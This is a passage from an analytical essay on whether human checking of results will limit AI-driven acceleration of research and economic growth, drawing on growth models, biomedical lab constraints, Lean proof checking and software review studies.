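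These problems are much easier to experiment on than most frontier research, because scoring usually took under ten minutes and nothing required more than one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. They found no genuinely new component in 540 submitted solutions, but the human experts produced none either. Claude Fable 5.1 also checked its results less carefully than the strongest human experts did. It rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result would hold, while those experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any smaller improvement.

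How far this eases the bottleneck depends on how much of the remaining work people still do. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that each point on an index of AI capabilities raises research productivity by about 9 percent, and that it would have to raise it by 15 percent for progress to accelerate without more computing power or people. Jaffe and Sherburn add the gain from better-chosen experiments and find that, if AI ran the whole laboratory, it would pass the threshold for acceleration at most of the plausible values of the model's main uncertain parameter. If a third of research spending still went to people, AI would pass the threshold only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

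### Laboratories and living things

In biology, some waiting is hard to avoid however well researchers choose their experiments. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviews published reports of AI and robots speeding up research. Based on the upper range of these reports, it uses possible future speedups of 100-fold for cognitive tasks and 25-fold for physical ones. Many of the reports concern narrow tasks. For instance, one automated system ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as doing them by hand.

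They then applied these factors to a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months consist of biological processes, such as cell growth, that nobody can speed up. If AI sped up only the cognitive work, the project would take 12.2 months. If the other laboratory work were sped up too, it would take 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup. The three fixed months would then make up 83 percent of the project, up from 8 percent, and even infinitely fast AI and robots could not achieve more than a twelvefold speedup.

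Eight senior biomedical researchers thought some of these factors were too optimistic. Seven of the eight said this about carrying out experiments, as did all seven who answered about designing them. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had studied effects three months after a treatment. The researchers found large speedups more plausible in writing and publishing papers. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review took 17 weeks. By another estimate, reviewers spend only about six hours on each review per round. Checking can therefore take up much of a project's total time even when it needs little labour, and a faster reviewer would not help much if the manuscript still sat in a queue.

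The maximum speedup can also differ depending on whether it is measured by time or money. Hebenstreit and colleagues calculate how long one project takes, whereas Jones's formula measures progress per dollar. A well-funded laboratory could run a hundred three-month studies at once and get far more results each year, but it could not speed up a series in which each study depends on the last.

Benjamin Jones adds that fields of research can hold one another back, which he calls a "double bottleneck". Rapid progress against cancer would extend lives less if heart disease and dementia remained as hard to treat as they are now. Similarly, economic growth could become ten times faster only if research sped up in most fields, including those that depend on slow experiments. A much smaller acceleration would still make a large difference over time. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent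 a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times as high as today, rather than about 15 times.

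## Whether checking stays the slow step

The gains from faster generation are tightly limited only if checking stays slow and remains a sizeable share of the work. Nobody can observe how much work checking will take in ten years, but mathematics and software offer some evidence because AI already produces large amounts of proofs and code.

### Cheap execution, expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the output. The cost of automation falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification can't fall in the same way, because it depends on people's time and experience, and on how long they must wait to see how things turned out. As automation gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap to do but too expensive to verify. Catalini and his co-authors think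 this explains why the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds.

They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing years of routine work, so if AI takes over the entry-level jobs, fewer people will become experts. Senior experts are also turning what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. Companies will then be tempted to use unverified output, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. That would avoid the bottleneck by letting standards fall, which Baumol disliked.

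The human limit on verification is an assumption of this model, not a measured trend. The assumption is plausible for a referee who reads every line of a proof, but less so for one who reads only the steps that a program has flagged. The prediction about senior experts also gives a reason to doubt the assumption, because if their recorded judgement can train systems to do their work, it may also train systems to do their checking.

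### AI that checks AI

The natural reply is that AI can take over checking too, a point Benjamin Jones makes in a footnote. When one mistake can ruin a project, laboratories add verification tasks, which people and AI can share. Jones writes that advances in AI's ability to verify its own work may then be critical, both for using AI on more tasks and for reducing costly human checking.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory's results contain 100 errors. A checker that catches 90 percent of them leaves ten, and a second, equally accurate checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's leaves about one. But if 50 of the errors come from a misconception that every checker shares, at least those 50 will remain however many checkers the laboratory adds.

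People still have to find out how reliable the AI checkers are, but they can do this by examining a sample of results. If experts examine 3,000 accepted results chosen at random and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is wrong. That takes the same work whether AI produced ten thousand results or ten million. Each new model or field would need a new sample, and the method works only where experts can recognise errors. It also gives poor protection against a rare, disastrous mistake. Even so, human work would grow much more slowly than the number of results, because it would depend on the number of fields and models.

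### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can avoid shared blind spots by using a proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The program does not rely on a language model's judgement, so a model's misconceptions do not affect whether a step passes.

About 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026, or roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's November post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. For these, a computer can confirm that the proof follows from its assumptions, which would otherwise take weeks of a referee's attention. The other 400 or so still need a reader, human or AI.

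OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. A proof checker would reject a step with the wrong sign, but it would accept a theorem stated with the wrong sign if the proof still worked. The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only errors that someone noticed within a day, so they don't show that the error rate is very low.

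A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A statement that overlooks this convention may be true for a reason nobody intended. A theorem may also assume conditions that contradict each other, in which case its proof can be valid even though the theorem applies to nothing. Somebody therefore has to compare the definitions and the theorem with the original problem.

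Reading the definitions that a formally checked proof depends on is usually much less work than reading the proof. If a hundred-page argument depends on two pages of definitions, a person only has to check those two pages. People still have to work out whether the result matters and why it is true, which happens during the slower process of acceptance.

Most sciences have nothing like a proof checker. AI can search a medical paper for statistical mistakes, but if the patients in the trial were unusual, only new data will reveal it. Checking the result then requires another experiment, which faster reading does not speed up.

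### More code, but not many more releases

Software falls between mathematics and medicine in how much of the checking can be automated. Automated tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so developers usually also review each other's changes.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, but the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. If review had been a fixed bottleneck, the changes should have piled up or a larger share of bad ones should have got through.

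This is encouraging but limited evidence. Developers with a target can split their work into smaller changes, which raises the count without producing more software. Developers also reverse only the mistakes that somebody noticed and thought worth undoing. And when the number of changes doubles while the share reversed stays the same, the number of reversals doubles too.

In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

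Slow checking could produce this gap, but so could any other slow step. By Amdahl's law, if coding took 36 percent of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by only 30 percent if the other steps took as long as before. Those steps would include review and testing, but also deciding what to build, agreeing on a design and dealing with users. Developers may also be using AI to write code that wasn't worth writing before, or putting more into each release. Weak demand could also contribute, since faster review would not by itself make people download more software.

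Measuring where the changes wait would help identify the cause. Checking is the likely cause if they sit in a queue for review, but not if developers approve them quickly and no release follows. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes doubled without a rise in the share reversed. That is mild evidence against review as the cause there, but the gap that Demirer and co-authors found could have a different cause elsewhere.

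### How fast people's share has to shrink

The bottleneck argument can fail even if AI never takes over all of the checking. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, growth can continue while people remain essential, provided that their share of the tasks keeps shrinking. The outcome depends on how quickly that share shrinks.

Jones and Tonetti estimate the historical rate of automation for the American economy. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". Halving the automation rate lowers their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people in private business from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

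The March 2026 version of their model starts with one of two automation rates. Machines take over 1.7 percent of people's remaining tasks each year if AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, and 4 percent if every industry becomes like the computer industry. New ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the additional output pays for more research. If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, the long-run outcome depends approximately on this ratio:

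(growth of people's productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

Growth eventually explodes if the ratio is above one. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their remaining tasks by 0.5 percent a year and that total output grows by 3 percent a year. With σ at 0.3, the ratio is above one when the automation rate exceeds 1.75 percent a year. The historical rate falls just short of that, while the computer industry's rate gives a ratio of about two.

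Growth accelerates in the historical case, but so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. At the computer industry's rate, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Later figures are somewhat higher. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones shows growth rising from 2 to 3 percent over the coming decades if historical trends continue, and to 13 percent by 2040 if all machines improve as fast as computers have. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth*, a critical blog post from July 2026, gives the model's σ as 0.2 and its automation rate as about 2 percent. If the other inputs have not changed, a σ of 0.2 moves the threshold to 2 percent a year, so the economy would still be almost exactly at the threshold.

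Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which 3 percent of tasks always need people. Growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. If checking were one of them, long-run growth would depend on how quickly people became better at checking. But if automation continues at its historical rate, this case looks the same for the next 75 years as one with full automation.

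### Two conditions for AI research

AI research could accelerate much sooner than the whole economy. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli asks whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research without more researchers or computing power. That would require two things to improve quickly enough.

Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If it rises too slowly, the tasks left to humans hold back the rest, as in Baumol's cost disease. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. If AI learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computers would have to spread their work over more tasks, so the laboratory would have more kinds of automated researcher without any increase in total automated research labour.

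For each condition, Tadepalli calculates how many times a quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. For efficiency, the quantity is the amount of work AI can do on a given set of computers. For capability, it is the ceiling that the human tasks place on research. Research keeps accelerating only when both numbers are above one, because progress then more than offsets the extra effort that the next advance requires.

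The capability estimate relies on time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR measures. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Slightly less than half of the growth in horizons came from better software. The economic model counts only this part because it holds computing power fixed.

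The resulting estimate is 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions therefore hold at the central estimates, though the efficiency condition only barely does. Both held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the data are too weak and too historical to estimate one.

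These results count against the bottleneck argument. Efficiency was the lower number in 80 percent of the simulations, which means the usual obstacle was a shortage of automated labour rather than the tasks left to people. The value of σ also mattered little. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, but the central capability estimate would be about 1.35 even if σ were zero. Knowing σ exactly would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 percent.

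However, in the model a task's length determines whether AI can do it, and checking might not fit that pattern. If a system succeeds half of the time, somebody still has to find out which attempts succeeded. The 80 percent horizon has doubled as quickly as the 50 percent one, so reliability is improving too, but that doesn't show that AI can recognise its own failures. If people had to do a tenth of the work forever, the capability condition would eventually fail, although at σ = 0.61 the ceiling would still be about 370 times what people could achieve alone.

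The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use. Tadepalli calls computing power one of the largest potential bottlenecks, and Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggested that having plenty of researchers could not make up for a shortage of it. The 49 percent figure is therefore about whether AI can replace human thinking in research. Even if it is right, research could still stall for lack of experiments.

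### Why the two models disagree

Both papers use the same basic model of complementary tasks, and in both, people's share of the tasks can shrink towards zero, but the papers' numbers are very different.

| | Jones and Tonetti | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| What might accelerate | The whole economy | AI research with fixed staff and computing power |
| σ | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Yearly fall in people's share of tasks | 1.7 percent, or 4 percent at the computer industry's rate | About 69 percent, from better software alone |
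| Time for that share to halve | 41 years, or 17 | 7 months |
| Evidence for the rate | Tasks that machines took over in past decades | Tasks that AI has completed in tests since 2023 |

The gap in the third row accounts for most of the disagreement. It partly reflects a real difference between industries, since software is easier to automate than nursing, but it also reflects what each paper counts. Jones and Tonetti count tasks that machines have taken over, while Tadepalli counts tasks that AI can complete in a test. The delay between passing a test and taking over the task can be long. Charles Jones points out that more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 race for self-driving cars organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. An AI system might likewise be better than any referee at finding errors for years before journals let it replace one.

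Critics of Jones and Tonetti think their past data are the wrong guide. Bayesian Investor objects that they take a fixed set of tasks and extend a century-old trend in which a long tail of tasks is slow to automate. AI that can learn almost any task may have broken that trend, and their data end between 2017 and 2023. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker by about 2030 and, mainly for that reason, predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this forecast, bottlenecks would remain after robots reach that level, but most would be physical limits, such as energy, rather than human labour.

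Jones and Tonetti defend treating the list of tasks as fixed. When tasks are complements, adding another essential task can lower output, because it adds another possible weak link. They therefore treat an invention as a new way to do an old task. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version of their model in which new products bring new tasks, and found that it made many of the same predictions.

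This answer works quite well for checking. A proof checker is a new way to do something mathematicians have always done, so it fits the model without lengthening the list. Tadepalli also keeps a fixed list and still finds a self-sustaining acceleration plausible, so a fixed list alone doesn't make growth slow. Critics have a stronger case when they question the automation rate.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a different problem with Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, new ideas improve machines on all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors have good reason to work on the bottleneck. If checking became the bottleneck, a better way to check would be very valuable. Coey adds that machines may also make people more productive at bottleneck tasks without replacing them. For example, an AI system could direct a referee to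 the three doubtful steps in a proof. The model rules this out because a machine or a person does each task alone.

Both points make it less likely that checking will stay as slow as it is now. But a strong incentive does not guarantee an invention. Schools and hospitals have been expensive for decades, which gave inventors a strong incentive to make teaching and nursing as productive as manufacturing, and they have not succeeded.
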